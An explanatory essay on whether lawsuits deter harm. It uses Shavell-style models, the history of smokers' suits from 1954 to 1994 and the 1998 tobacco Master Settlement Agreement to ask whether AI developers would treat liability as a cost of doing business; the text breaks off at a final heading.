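# Tobacco lawsuits as a cost of doing business, and whether AI developers would treat liability the same way

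## How lawsuits are meant to make companies safer, and when they only add a cost

Tort law lets injured people sue those who harmed them. A successful suit compensates the victim, and the prospect of being sued gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Economists call it deterrence when someone changes their conduct to avoid having to pay. American cigarette makers are the usual example of an industry that lawsuits failed to deter. From the 1950s to the 1990s they won almost every case that smokers brought. They settled with the states in 1998 for more than $200 billion and went on to lose many jury trials, but they stayed very profitable.

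Commentators now apply the tobacco example to technology companies. Yusuf, in *Is big tech facing its big tobacco moment?*, argues that Meta (which owns Instagram) and Google (which owns YouTube) can treat court awards as "a cost of doing business". *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) extends the comparison to AI companies, citing Florida's suit against OpenAI and a settlement by the chatbot maker Character.AI. Much of the interest is in frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) suggests that American courts may turn out to be the industry's most powerful regulator. Whether courts can regulate the industry depends on how much a company's liability costs fall when it makes its product safer.

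### The legal terms

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Most American tort cases are about negligence, under which the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula, which Cooter (1999) restates in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*. Omitting a precaution is negligent when B is less than p times L, where B is the burden of the precaution, p is the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens. For example, if the law values a death at more than $1 million, it is negligent to skip a $100 safety check that would lower the chance of a death by one in ten thousand.

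Courts tend to judge how carefully a defendant carried out an activity, and seldom ask whether the activity was justified. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts in AI cases, similarly, to check whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

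Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts impose this rule on an activity only if it is uncommon and stays highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Storing explosives in a town and keeping wild animals both qualify. The Harvard legal economist Shavell (2018) calls the requirement that the activity be uncommon a serious mistake, because it exempts every common activity, however dangerous. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large, but they add that courts are reluctant to extend the rule to new activities. Makers of ordinary products face a mixture of strict liability and negligence that varies by state. One common claim against them is for a design defect, meaning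 that the design makes a whole product line unreasonably dangerous.

Most viable claims end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays an agreed sum, the claimant drops the suit, and no court rules on who was right. A defendant that fights and loses ordinarily owes compensatory damages, which are meant to equal the harm. If its conduct was malicious, oppressive or fraudulent, a jury may add punitive damages to punish it and discourage such conduct. Juries get little guidance on the amount. Cooter reported punitive awards ranging from 0.1 to 410,000 times the compensatory damages, though the US Supreme Court has since set limits.

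### When a precaution pays for itself

Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) presents the standard model. A company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The right level of care minimises the total cost to society, x + p(x)h, which is the spending on care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the company pays for both, so it chooses that level to minimise its own costs. Under negligence the court sets its standard of reasonable care at that level, and the company meets the standard because spending slightly less would leave it owing damages for every accident. Both rules therefore produce the right amount of care. Strict liability requires less information, because the court has to measure only the harm. To apply negligence, the court must also know what each precaution costs and how well it works.

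All this assumes that victims collect in full. Suppose they do not, and let q be the share of the harm that the company expects to pay for. A precaution that costs C and prevents harm worth H then makes financial sense to the company only if

C < q × H.

Suppose a product causes $400 million of harm a year, and a redesign costing $30 million a year would prevent $100 million of it. A company that pays for all the harm (q = 1) would save $100 million in claims, so it redesigns. A company that pays for a fifth of the harm (q = 0.2) would save only $20 million, so it does better to leave the product alone and keep paying $80 million a year in claims. The redesign saves the company money only when q is above 0.3.

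Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 1/q, which here means awarding each victim who wins five times the loss. The company's expected bill would return to $400 million, and the redesign would again reduce it by $100 million. If a charge of $2 on each of the 200 million units the company sells in a year replaced the lawsuits, the bill would also be $400 million, but the redesign would not reduce it, even if the charge were $20.

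| What the company pays | Yearly cost, product unchanged | Yearly cost with the $30m redesign | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm (q = 1) | $400m | $330m | Redesign |
| A fifth of the harm (q = 0.2) | $80m | $90m | Leave it alone |
| A fifth of the harm, with damages multiplied by five | $400m | $330m | Redesign |
| $2 on each of 200 million units | $400m | $430m | Leave it alone |

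Multiplied damages and the unit charge cost the company the same if it does nothing to make its product safer, but only multiplied damages give it a reason to improve safety.

### Why companies pay for less harm than they cause

The expense of suing is enough by itself to keep q below 1. Shavell gives an example in which a $1 precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 loss from 100% to 1%. If victims always sued, companies would take the precaution, and the total cost to society, including lawsuits, would fall from $100 to $4. But a suit costs $200, so nobody sues and nobody takes the precaution.

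Proof is another obstacle, because courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the injury. A company whose product causes 40 per cent of the cases of a disease can therefore win against every patient. Some victims never suspect anyone. Van der Merwe and his co-authors imagine a thief who uses an AI system to steal bank login details. The account holder may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

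Delay also weakens the incentive to be safe. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, notes that a $25 billion penalty over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which concerned the privacy of Facebook users, arrived nearly ten years after many of the details came out. For a company that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a dollar due in ten years costs about 39 cents today, unless the court adds interest. Limited assets weaken the incentive too, because a company whose assets are worth less than the harm it might do has no financial reason to worry about the excess.

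A multiplier is the textbook remedy for all of these except the last. If a company that causes harm h pays with probability q, setting damages at h/q makes its expected payment equal to h. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) conclude that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. By this reasoning, a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay a multiple of the harm, while a firm that does the same damage in plain sight should pay only for the harm itself. American law instead emphasizes how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive awards against a corporation do much to punish the employees at fault, since shareholders and customers bear the cost.

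*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) points out that the 1/q formula assumes q stays the same whatever the company does. Often q falls as conduct improves, because a careful company can more easily persuade a court that it met the standard. Suppose the redesign lowers q from 0.2 to 0.1. Yearly claims then drop from $80 million to $30 million (a tenth of $300 million), and the $50 million saved exceeds the redesign's $30 million cost, so the company redesigns without any multiplier. A fivefold multiplier would now be far too high, because the company would save $250 million by taking a precaution that prevents $100 million of harm. In Craswell's account, behaviour depends much more on how the expected penalty changes with conduct than on the level of that penalty.

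A safer design can also raise the share, because it gives earlier customers an argument that the company could have introduced it sooner. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005) examines this problem in the case of cigarettes. American courts exclude some evidence of this kind, but the rule has many exceptions. If the redesign raised q from 0.2 to 0.3, yearly claims would rise to $90 million, not counting the cost of the redesign. The economist Steven Garber calls liability that makes conduct less safe "misdeterrence". Givelber thinks the effect seldom prevents an obvious repair, such as putting a light over a dark staircase, because leaving the danger in place invites future claims. Cigarettes had no such simple repair, and smokers' own knowledge of the danger already gave the companies a good defence, so looking for a safer cigarette offered them little legal benefit and carried some legal risk.

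Fear of creating evidence could also discourage AI developers from investigating or documenting what their models might do, as van der Merwe and colleagues warn. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to press for less candour in public as well, since punitive damages depend on whether a company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. The companies can answer that frequent warnings and real safeguards are evidence of care. Candour lowers q if juries accept that argument, but otherwise the most honest developers face the greatest risk of punitive damages.

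### Pricing harm, and failing to price it

"A cost of doing business" is usually a complaint about how companies treat lawsuits, but to an economist it comes close to describing success. Strict liability is meant to make accidents a cost that managers try to reduce, like wages or steel. In Shavell's analysis, a tax can have the same effect if it equals the activity's expected harm. A company that faces the right price will sometimes pay it and carry on, and it should. If the redesign cost $130 million a year to prevent $100 million of harm, leaving the product alone would be the better choice even at q = 1. Pricing fails when the company's liability bill does not fall as the product gets safer, or falls by much less than the harm does.

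A flat charge per unit fails in this way, and courts can impose something similar without intending to. They have sometimes divided damages by market share when nobody could tell which manufacturer's drug injured a particular patient. Shavell points out that a firm whose drug has fewer side effects then pays as much as a rival of the same size with a worse drug.

A company exposed to lawsuits may escape payment because victims do not sue or cannot win. It may pay without changing its product or conduct, in which case the liability is priced in as a running cost. Or it may change because the precaution costs less than the claims it avoids. The court record alone is a poor guide to which of these has happened, because a company that has never paid may have escaped, or may have changed so early that nobody had grounds to sue. In Shavell's model, a negligence rule that works perfectly produces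 no findings of liability, since every company meets the standard.

If a company pays damages but doesn't change its behavior, the harm continues and the lawsuit adds legal costs. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. He calls a suit that has no effect on care "a pure waste", though he doesn't count compensation itself as a benefit, and victims would. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) observe in *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages* that legal costs also upset the basic principle that damages should equal the harm. When an accident leads to a lawsuit, society bears the legal costs as well as the harm.

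There is a reasonable case for forbidding some harms rather than pricing them. Cooter distinguishes allowing an activity at a price, which suits a factory whose noise annoys the neighbours, from prohibiting it and penalising anyone who does it anyway. No sum of money would leave a parent indifferent to the death of a child, so damages cannot compensate for it, and a community may reasonably prefer to forbid people to expose children to certain risks. To enforce a prohibition, damages have to exceed whatever the wrongdoer gained by breaking it. Anyone who takes this view has good reason to compare a verdict with the company's profit from the forbidden conduct, which may be a small part of its income.

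### Safer products and fewer sales

Liability can also reduce harm without changing the product. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) separates care, or how safely someone does something, from activity, or how much they do it. For a driver, care means speed and attention, and activity means the number of miles driven. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing for the accidents they still cause, so they have no reason to consider those accidents when deciding whether to make a trip, and they drive too much. Under strict liability, they pay for those accidents and drive less. Businesses that are strictly liable include the expected cost of accidents in their prices. If taxi drivers must pay for every pedestrian they hit, they will raise their fares by that expected cost, and people will take fewer taxis.

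Pass-through is the share of a cost that a company recovers by raising its prices. If the maker in the earlier example passes on the full $2 charge, the price rises by $2, some customers stop buying, and total harm falls because fewer people use the product, though each unit is as dangerous as before. If nobody knows how to make the product safer, lower sales are the only way the charge can reduce harm, and the reduction may be large. If a $30 million redesign would make it safer, the charge has failed to bring about most of the possible improvement.

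Customers can press companies to be safer by buying the safer brand, but only if they know which brand that is. Shavell gives the example of food poisoning. If diners know the average risk of eating out but cannot tell which restaurants are safer, a restaurant that spends money on hygiene cannot charge more, and competition gives it no reason to keep spending. People outside the sale have even less influence. A pedestrian who might be hit by a taxi is not its customer, so he cannot take his business elsewhere. Weil bases much of the argument for AI liability on third parties like this, who are harmed when a system fails.

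### The claim about technology companies

Yusuf supports the claim by comparing verdicts with earnings. A California jury found that the design of Instagram and YouTube had contributed to a girl's anxiety and depression, and the damages were $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube. Yusuf puts these at 0.006 per cent of Meta's annual net income and 0.001 per cent of the annual net income of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A $375 million award against Meta in New Mexico was 0.5 per cent of Meta's annual net income. Yusuf argues that companies absorb payments of this size into their legal reserves and don't change the design of the product.

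Later events have weakened the argument that penalties are too small to deter. Olson counts $42 billion in recent penalties and settlements against Meta. That includes the $25 billion Cambridge Analytica penalty, which Meta expects to overturn and legal experts expect an appeal court to reduce, and a $17 billion settlement with states over teenagers' mental health. The settlement alone is nearly a quarter of Meta's annual income, which Yusuf puts at $74 billion. But deterrence depends less on the size of the bill than on how much a safer product would reduce it. A verdict of a few million dollars can deter if thousands of similar claims could follow and a cheap redesign would prevent them, whereas even a $42 billion bill can leave a product unchanged if the company would have owed the same with a safer one.

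The argument that companies treat liability as a cost of doing business is stronger when it doesn't rest on comparing damages with profits. Harm from a mass-market product affects many people and often appears years later. Few of them sue, and fewer can prove what hurt them, while the company keeps selling. When the company does have to pay, it owes a lump sum for past conduct or a levy on sales. Customers pay much of this through higher prices, and safety improvements made today would not reduce it. Liability then works as a tax on being in the business. Cigarette makers lived with such a tax for decades. On this argument, AI developers would do the same, budgeting for legal costs alongside chips and salaries and spending no more on safety than they would have anyway. Yusuf does not go quite so far, and credits the 1998 tobacco settlement with changing the industry's incentives because it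 was so large and restricted advertising. Whether it did so depends on how the settlement calculated what each company owed, not on its size.

Weil holds nearly the opposite view about AI. Under strict liability, a developer would bear the full social cost of its systems and would keep investing in precautions until another dollar of safety prevented less than a dollar of harm. This is Shavell's model with q equal to 1. Van der Merwe and his co-authors also favour liability but expect it to fall well short of that, because victims will struggle to trace an injury to a particular developer, and because some harms, such as interference in an election, hardly amount to an injury anyone can sue over. If they had to choose, they would prioritise ex ante regulation, which sets rules a company must meet before any harm happens.

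## Smokers' lawsuits from 1954 to 1994, which the tobacco companies almost always won

On 10 March 1954 Ira Lowe, a factory worker in St. Louis who had lung cancer, sued the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds. Neither he nor any of the hundreds of other smokers and bereaved families who sued over the next forty years collected any money. *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States* (Douglas, Davis and Beasley, 2006) divides the period into two waves, from 1954 to 1973 and from 1983 to 1992, with very few suits in the decade between. It counts one verdict for a plaintiff across both waves, which an appeal court reversed.

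### Counting the suits

Sources agree that the companies paid plaintiffs nothing, but their counts of the suits differ almost threefold. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) collects four of the five counts below, including those of the political scientist Lynn Mather and the journalist Peter Pringle. The fifth comes from *Measurement of U.S. Tobacco Liabilities* (Miller, 2000), written by an actuary.

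| Who counted | Period | Suits filed |
|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds, in a confidential memo | 1954 to June 1980 | 127 |
| Engstrom and Rabin, from Rabin's interviews with lawyers | 1950s to early 1990s | 275 to 350 |
| Miller | 1954 to 1990 | more than 300 |
| Mather | 1950s to 1995 | more than 700 |
| Pringle | about forty years | 813 |

The lower figures are more consistent with each other. Reynolds's 127 suits, added to the 200 that Miller finds in the 1980s, make about 330. The often-cited figure of about 800 comes from Pringle's book *Cornered* (1998), and nobody has fully reconciled it with the others. Part of the gap may come from suits by asbestos manufacturers, which wanted the cigarette companies to share the cost of compensating workers who had smoked. Miller counts more than 300 of these before 1990, all of which the cigarette companies won. These suits can't explain Mather's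 total, which covers only smokers and their families, but a later end date may partly explain it, because litigation was growing fast by then. *Lawsuits Facing the Cigarette Industry*, a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, found that the suits pending against each of the five largest companies rose about tenfold between 1994 and 1997.

Accounts that use the higher figure sometimes add that the companies lost twice. Melton, in *Tobacco Litigation Trials*, mentions "a few" wins for plaintiffs, all reversed on appeal. One of the two losses is *Cipollone v. Liggett*, which every history describes. The other is probably *Horton v. American Tobacco*, a Mississippi case in which a jury found for a dead smoker's family in 1990 but awarded no damages.

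Few suits reached trial. Reynolds counted eight trials by 1980, and the *Los Angeles Times* counted 21 by December 1996, including a few after 1994. About twenty trials produced one award against the companies, so their win rate at trial was roughly 95 per cent. After appeals, it was 100 per cent, whether measured across cases tried or cases filed.

### The smoker's choice, the cause of the disease and the warning label

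The companies' main defense in court was assumption of risk, the rule that people who knowingly accept a danger cannot recover damages when it injures them. Smokers had been calling cigarettes "coffin nails" for decades, and every packet had carried a federal warning since 1966. Miller describes juries in the first wave that believed smoking caused lung cancer but still found for the company because the smoker had chosen to smoke. The defense kept working in the second wave. *R.J. Reynolds Not Liable for Smoker's Death* (Corwin, 1985) reports that a Santa Barbara jury voted nine to three for the company against the family of John Galbraith, who had smoked for 54 years.

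By then many states had dropped the old rule that any fault on the victim's part defeated the claim, and had juries divide the blame instead. A smoker could recover part of the loss if the company was at least half responsible, and in about ten states even if its share was smaller. Juries could still put most of the blame on the smoker.

The companies also denied that cigarettes caused the disease. Mesothelioma hardly ever has a cause other than asbestos, but smoking has no such signature illness, so the companies' lawyers could point to a plaintiff's job, diet, family history or local air. Lung cancer patients had a good answer in statistics. Miller cites a study in which male smokers developed lung cancer at 22 times the rate of non-smokers, which implies that about 95 per cent of the smokers' cases would not have occurred if they had not smoked, far above the "more likely than not" standard.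 But the link is weaker for other smoking-related diseases, and even in a lung cancer case the plaintiff had to pay for experts in pathology, cancer and epidemiology to prove that smoking was the cause.

The two defences were hard to reconcile, since a smoker could hardly have accepted a risk that did not exist. *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* (Levin, 1987) quotes the law professor Richard Daynard, who organised support for the plaintiffs' lawyers, calling this a "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose defense". The companies' lawyers avoided this problem by referring to "claimed" risks and arguing that smokers had heard the claims, whether or not they were true.

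The warning label gave the companies a third defence. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, adopted a rule requiring packets and advertisements to state that smoking might cause death from cancer. Congress overrode it the next year with a milder label, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and forbade states to require a different one. A former chairman of the commission, who had worked on the bill as a Senate aide, told Levin that the industry "basically wrote the statute". Two decades later the companies argued that the act also blocked, or pre-empted, damages claims under state law, because a state that let juries punish a company for an inadequate warning would in effect be demanding a different label. A federal appeal court accepted this in 1986, which threatened the inadequate-warning claims on which most of the suits depended.

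### Never settling, and outspending the other side

These arguments would have helped the companies in any trial, but most plaintiffs never got to one. *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) describes a strategy of making each suit as expensive as possible and never offering a settlement. In 1977 J.F. Hind of R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company should "refuse to settle any case for any amount". Reynolds's lawyers explained in 1980 that if the industry lost or settled any case, thousands of other people would file claims, and even small payments to all of them would be prohibitive.

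In 1987 smoking was killing more than 300,000 Americans a year. If each victim's family had collected $400,000, the sum the *Cipollone* jury awarded a year later, the tobacco companies would have owed $120 billion a year, about four times the retail sales of all cigarettes in the country. Guardino and Daynard (2005) argue in *Punishing Tobacco Industry Misconduct* that this is why the companies spent far more on defending a case than it would have cost to settle. They were protecting a reputation for being impossible to beat, which discouraged others from suing.

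The companies began putting pressure on plaintiffs soon after they filed suit. In a 1982 training manual, the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson instructed investigators to search court, property and voting records and then interview everyone who knew the smoker. They were to start with old schoolfriends and former colleagues, whom the plaintiff was less likely to have warned, before moving on to the family. Company lawyers questioned Rose Cipollone under oath for four days, including about whether she bit her nails, and questioned one of her expert witnesses for twelve days. The companies also resisted handing over their own documents. When courts ordered them to, they usually obtained orders that stopped the plaintiff's lawyers from sharing the papers, so each new lawyer had to begin again.

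Some judges objected to the companies' advantage in resources. In *Thayer v. Liggett & Myers*, a 1970 Michigan case, the widow who sued had two lawyers from a five-man firm. Liggett had the largest law firm in western Michigan and another large one from New York. When asked whether it belonged to the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, Liggett replied "not applicable", though the court found that it was a member. The judge wrote that a party with such resources could make adequate preparation too costly for its opponent. The jury found for Liggett after a five-week trial.

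The best-known description of the strategy comes from J. Michael Jordan, an outside lawyer for Reynolds. In April 1988 he told colleagues that a California lawyer had agreed to drop his cases against the industry. Paraphrasing General Patton, Jordan wrote that Reynolds had won them not by spending all its own money but "by making that other son of a bitch spend all his". In the full memo, which SourceWatch's *R.J. Reynolds Son-of-a-Bitch memo* reproduces, Jordan gives another reason. A recent court ruling allowed asbestos victims to collect their whole award from any solvent asbestos company, so their lawyers no longer needed the tobacco companies to pay a share. Jordan's boast is good evidence that the companies tried to make plaintiffs' lawyers run out of money, but expense only partly explains why they won these cases.

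### Cipollone v. Liggett

The case that came closest to ending the companies' winning record began in New Jersey in 1983, when Rose Cipollone, who had lung cancer, and her husband sued Liggett and two other manufacturers. Their lawyers were willing to spend far more than earlier plaintiffs' lawyers had, and obtained more internal documents and more testimony from company officials than anyone before them. Rose Cipollone died during the case, and her family continued it.

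The appeal court in this case accepted the warning-label defence in 1986, and the trial judge then had to dismiss several of the claims. He complained that the ruling let the industry deceive the public as long as it printed the required warning. The remaining claims went to a four-month trial in 1988. The jury found that Liggett had failed to warn smokers before 1966 and that this had helped cause Rose Cipollone's cancer. But it put 80 per cent of the blame on her, so under New Jersey law her estate received nothing. The jury also found that Liggett had broken express promises about its cigarettes, and separately awarded her husband $400,000 for that.

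An appeal court reversed the award. In June 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that smokers could not sue the companies for failing to warn them after 1969, but could still sue for fraud. The court in Newark scheduled a new trial, but the family dropped the case in November 1992, a few months before the trial was due to start. Their lawyer, Marc Edell, said the case had become "a financial drag".

The finances of the case explain his decision. Engstrom and Rabin put his firm's out-of-pocket spending at more than $500,000. Guardino and Daynard quote an earlier estimate from Rabin of more than $1 million, plus about $2 million of lawyers' time at normal rates. American injury lawyers usually take a third to 40 per cent of what the client recovers, so even if the $400,000 award had survived, the firm would have earned at most $160,000. In another New Jersey case, *Haines v. Liggett*, costs passed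 $5 million and the plaintiff's firm asked to withdraw, but the judge refused. A lawyer for Philip Morris said that the end of *Cipollone* sent "a message that these cases are very difficult and very expensive to try".

### Why the win rate is a poor measure of deterrence

Trial win rates describe only the cases that reach trial, which are an unusual sample. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (George Priest and Benjamin Klein, 1984) gives the standard explanation. Trials are expensive for both sides, so if they agree on who would probably win, they do better to settle. The cases that go to trial are mostly close ones, where each side can reasonably expect to win. If both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs should win about half of all trials, whether the law is generous to them or harsh. RAND Corporation analysts told Levin that plaintiffs in product cases generally did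 win nearly half.

The model also predicts that a defendant with more to lose than the plaintiff, because one defeat would invite other claims, will settle its weak cases and win most of the rest. Such a company could settle 290 suits for $1 million each, win the ten that went to trial, and have a perfect trial record after paying $290 million. The cigarette companies had an equally good record but paid plaintiffs nothing, because they settled no cases. The absence of any payment is therefore much better evidence about deterrence than the 95 per cent figure.

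The companies' refusal to settle produced a different kind of selection, in which money decided as much as merit which cases survived. By Levin's account, nearly 150 suits ended in the 1950s and 1960s, but only 10 or 15 of them ended with a verdict or a judge's ruling. In most of the others the plaintiffs gave up, so nobody can tell how many of those claims a jury would have upheld.

The companies' win rate leaves out the smokers who never sued. Only a tiny share of the people harmed by smoking filed suits, partly because the companies' tactics deterred the rest, according to the US health department's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* (2014). Even in 1986, the busiest year of the second wave, smokers and their families filed only about 85 suits, or one for every 3,500 deaths from smoking.

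### What the defence cost

The companies never disclosed what they spent on lawyers in these years, but Rabin thought it safe to assume that they spent considerably more than the plaintiffs. The published estimates are for later years or undated. Pringle's 1998 book put the industry's legal fees at more than $600 million a year, when the industry was also fighting lawsuits by the states. The reference work Tobacco in Australia gives an estimate of up to $900 million but doesn't say for which year. Americans smoked 583 billion cigarettes in 1986, or about 29 billion packs, so $600 million would come to about two cents a pack.

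This spending was a cost of doing business, but it went towards avoiding damages rather than paying them. A company that pays damages and carries on at least compensates some of its victims. The cigarette companies paid for none of the harm (q = 0 in the earlier formula), so no precaution could reduce their damages bill. A safer cigarette might have led to fewer suits and lower legal fees, but those fees came to only two cents a pack. The 1954–1994 record therefore shows how companies behave when they escape liability, but we can't infer from it how they would have responded to paying for the harm.

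Avoiding damages was also harder to sustain than absorbing them, because a defeat for one company would have encouraged claims against them all. Bennett LeBow, who controlled Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, told PBS that the other companies were paying his lawyers. The strategy also depended on plaintiffs running out of money first. In March 1994 about sixty law firms, many of them rich from asbestos cases, pledged $100,000 each to a single suit on behalf of addicted smokers. Two months later Mississippi sued the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies' best defence was that smokers had chosen to smoke, and they could not easily use it against a state.

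## The 1998 settlement with the American states and who paid for it

Mississippi sued the cigarette companies to recover what it had spent on sick smokers through Medicaid, the health insurance programme for poorer Americans that the states and the federal government fund together. More than 40 states eventually filed similar suits. The states claimed only for public spending, not for the smokers' illness and early death, which were a far greater harm.

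The companies' defence that smokers had chosen to smoke was weaker against the states, which had to pay for Medicaid patients' treatment whatever had caused the illness. Many states also sued under consumer protection and antitrust laws, which focused on the companies' conduct. Smokers' choices still mattered to the size of the claim, because the states had to show that the companies' misconduct had led to the spending. The states attributed all smoking-related Medicaid costs to misconduct, which assumed that nobody would have smoked if the companies had been honest. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, call this assumption unreasonable.

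The companies could also have argued that smokers save the public money by dying early. Viscusi had estimated that each pack sold in 1995 added 58 cents to the nation's medical costs but saved $1.26 in pensions and 24 cents in nursing-home care. With smaller items included, he put the net saving at 32 cents a pack. Viscusi and Hersch recount that Mississippi's lawyers attacked this argument in 1995, before the companies had made it, and called it "akin to robbing the graves of Mississippi smokers".

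### Why the companies settled, and on what terms

The companies settled before losing any of the states' cases, none of which reached a jury verdict. Viscusi and Hersch see no obvious legal reason for the companies to settle. The companies had a financial reason, since their share prices rose on news of a possible settlement. In 1997 they had offered to pay for a national settlement and accept federal regulation in return for protection from class actions and punitive damages. Congress increased the payments and dropped the protections, so the companies withdrew.

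In 1997 and 1998 the tobacco companies settled with the four states whose cases were most advanced. Mississippi got $3.6 billion, Florida $11.3 billion, Texas $15.3 billion and Minnesota $6.6 billion, or $36.8 billion in all. On 23 November 1998 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) with the other 46 states, at an estimated cost of $206 billion over 25 years. Because later payments are worth less than earlier ones, Gruber, Hartman and colleagues (2002), in *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement*, put the present value of the payments at about $105 billion.

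The companies also agreed to stop aiming advertisements at young people, to give up cartoon characters, and to take down their billboard and transit advertisements. They could no longer sell branded merchandise or pay to have cigarettes appear in films. They had to close the Tobacco Institute and two industry research bodies, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. Some of these terms required little change, since Reynolds had already retired its best-known cartoon, Joe Camel, a year earlier.

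In return, the states dropped their claims over past conduct. Under the *Master Settlement Agreement*, they also gave up any future claim for money over the use of tobacco products made in the ordinary course of business, including claims for health costs. Individual smokers kept their right to sue.

### How the formula works

The companies make their main payment every April, with no end date. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, each of the four original companies owes

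payment = s × B × I × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − V/V₀)].

B is a base amount fixed in the agreement. It was $4.5 billion in 2000 and $8 billion from 2004 to 2007, and has been $9 billion since 2018. I is an inflation factor, which grows each year by the greater of 3 per cent and the rise in consumer prices. V is the number of cigarettes that the four companies shipped within the United States in the previous year, and V₀ is a fixed starting volume of about 476 billion. If shipments are 10 per cent below that volume, the payment falls by 9.8 per cent. The company's share of the four companies' shipments is s.

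A company that sells twice as many cigarettes as a rival therefore pays twice as much. In 2004 the base amount of $8 billion, spread over the starting volume of 23.8 billion packs, came to about 34 cents a pack. An inflation increase roughly cancelled out a deduction for the four states that had settled separately. Viscusi and Hersch calculate 33 cents, or 40 cents with the four separate settlements included, and conclude that the MSA works as a cigarette tax.

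The formula also has a profit clause. If sales fall but the companies' combined operating profit exceeds its 1996 level, adjusted for inflation, the states recover up to a quarter of the excess, but no more than the amount deducted for lower sales.

None of these terms depends on how much harm the cigarettes cause. If Philip Morris had halved the risk of its cigarettes, it would have owed the same amount on every pack, and its total payment would have risen if the new cigarette had attracted customers from other brands. Viscusi and Hersch point out that even a completely safe cigarette would carry the full charge. The MSA is therefore a real example of the flat unit charge described earlier. The states' promise not to sue again removed another possible reward for making cigarettes safer. If the states had kept the right to claim for the health costs of cigarettes sold after 1998, a safer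 cigarette would have reduced the companies' future bills.

The payment formula covers only products that contain both nicotine and tobacco and that people burn or heat, so it excludes smokeless tobacco and nicotine products without tobacco. A company could lower its payments by persuading smokers to switch to those products, but not by improving the cigarette.

New companies pay too, although they cannot have taken part in the misconduct that the states alleged. The agreement encouraged each state to pass a law requiring manufacturers outside the settlement to put a similar sum per cigarette into escrow, as a reserve against future claims. States that did not pass and enforce such a law risked losing part of their own payments if the original companies lost market share. A manufacturer might recover its escrow money after 25 years if it could show that it had done nothing wrong. About 50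 more companies had joined the MSA by 2026, according to the South Carolina Attorney General (2026).

The states could have demanded a lump sum instead, as some anti-smoking campaigners wanted. Shareholders would have borne most of that cost, because a company cannot reduce a fixed debt by raising its prices. A lump sum would have shown owners that misconduct could cost them money. It would not have rewarded a safer cigarette either, since the debt would have been for past conduct. The states also had a reason to prefer a charge on sales, which could raise more in total than a single penalty because the companies had limited assets and smokers would help to pay.

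### Smokers paid at least the full charge

Philip Morris raised its wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the deal, and Reynolds followed at once. Analysts had expected 35 to 40 cents. In CBS News' *Cigarette Prices Going Up*, the Morgan Stanley analyst David Adelman called the settlement "a significant increase in the cost of doing business". He thought the companies also wanted to make it politically harder for states to raise cigarette taxes. The companies had already raised prices four times that year, by about 18.5 cents in total, partly to pay for the first four state settlements.

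Three comparisons suggest that the price rose by more than the charge:

| Comparison | Charge per pack | Price rise per pack | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris's wholesale rise on the day of the deal | 40 cents | 45 cents | 113% |
| Retail prices from 1998 to 1999, after discounts (Sloan and colleagues) | 40 cents | 64 cents | 160% |
| Fowler and Ford's estimate | 34 cents | about 50 cents | about 147% |

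The middle row comes from *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon, 2004), which subtracts a 9-cent rise in the value of coupons and promotions from a 73-cent rise in retail prices. The figure compares two years, so it may include price increases that the companies would have made anyway.

Fowler and Ford (2004), in *Has a quarter-trillion-dollar settlement helped the tobacco industry?*, found that cigarette companies passed on less than the full tax in their prices before the MSA and more than the full tax afterwards. They read this as a sign of greater market power. Their figures of 34 and 50 cents appear in Newswise's *Tobacco's Big Four Still Smokin' Despite Huge Penalty*, where Fowler adds that the four companies had gained market share. That looks wrong, because figures in Viscusi and Hersch show their combined share falling from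 97.5 per cent in 1998 to 92.4 per cent in 2002, as smokers switched to cheaper brands. The four could still have gained power over prices, since they could charge more per pack while losing some customers.

Later discounts returned some of the price increase to smokers. In 2005 dollars, the companies' spending on price promotions rose from $6.1 billion in 1998, or about 27 cents a pack, to $12.2 billion in 2005, or at least 62 cents a pack if sales were no higher than in 2002. Estimates based on prices just after the deal may therefore overstate what smokers paid in later years.

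### Why the companies could raise prices so much

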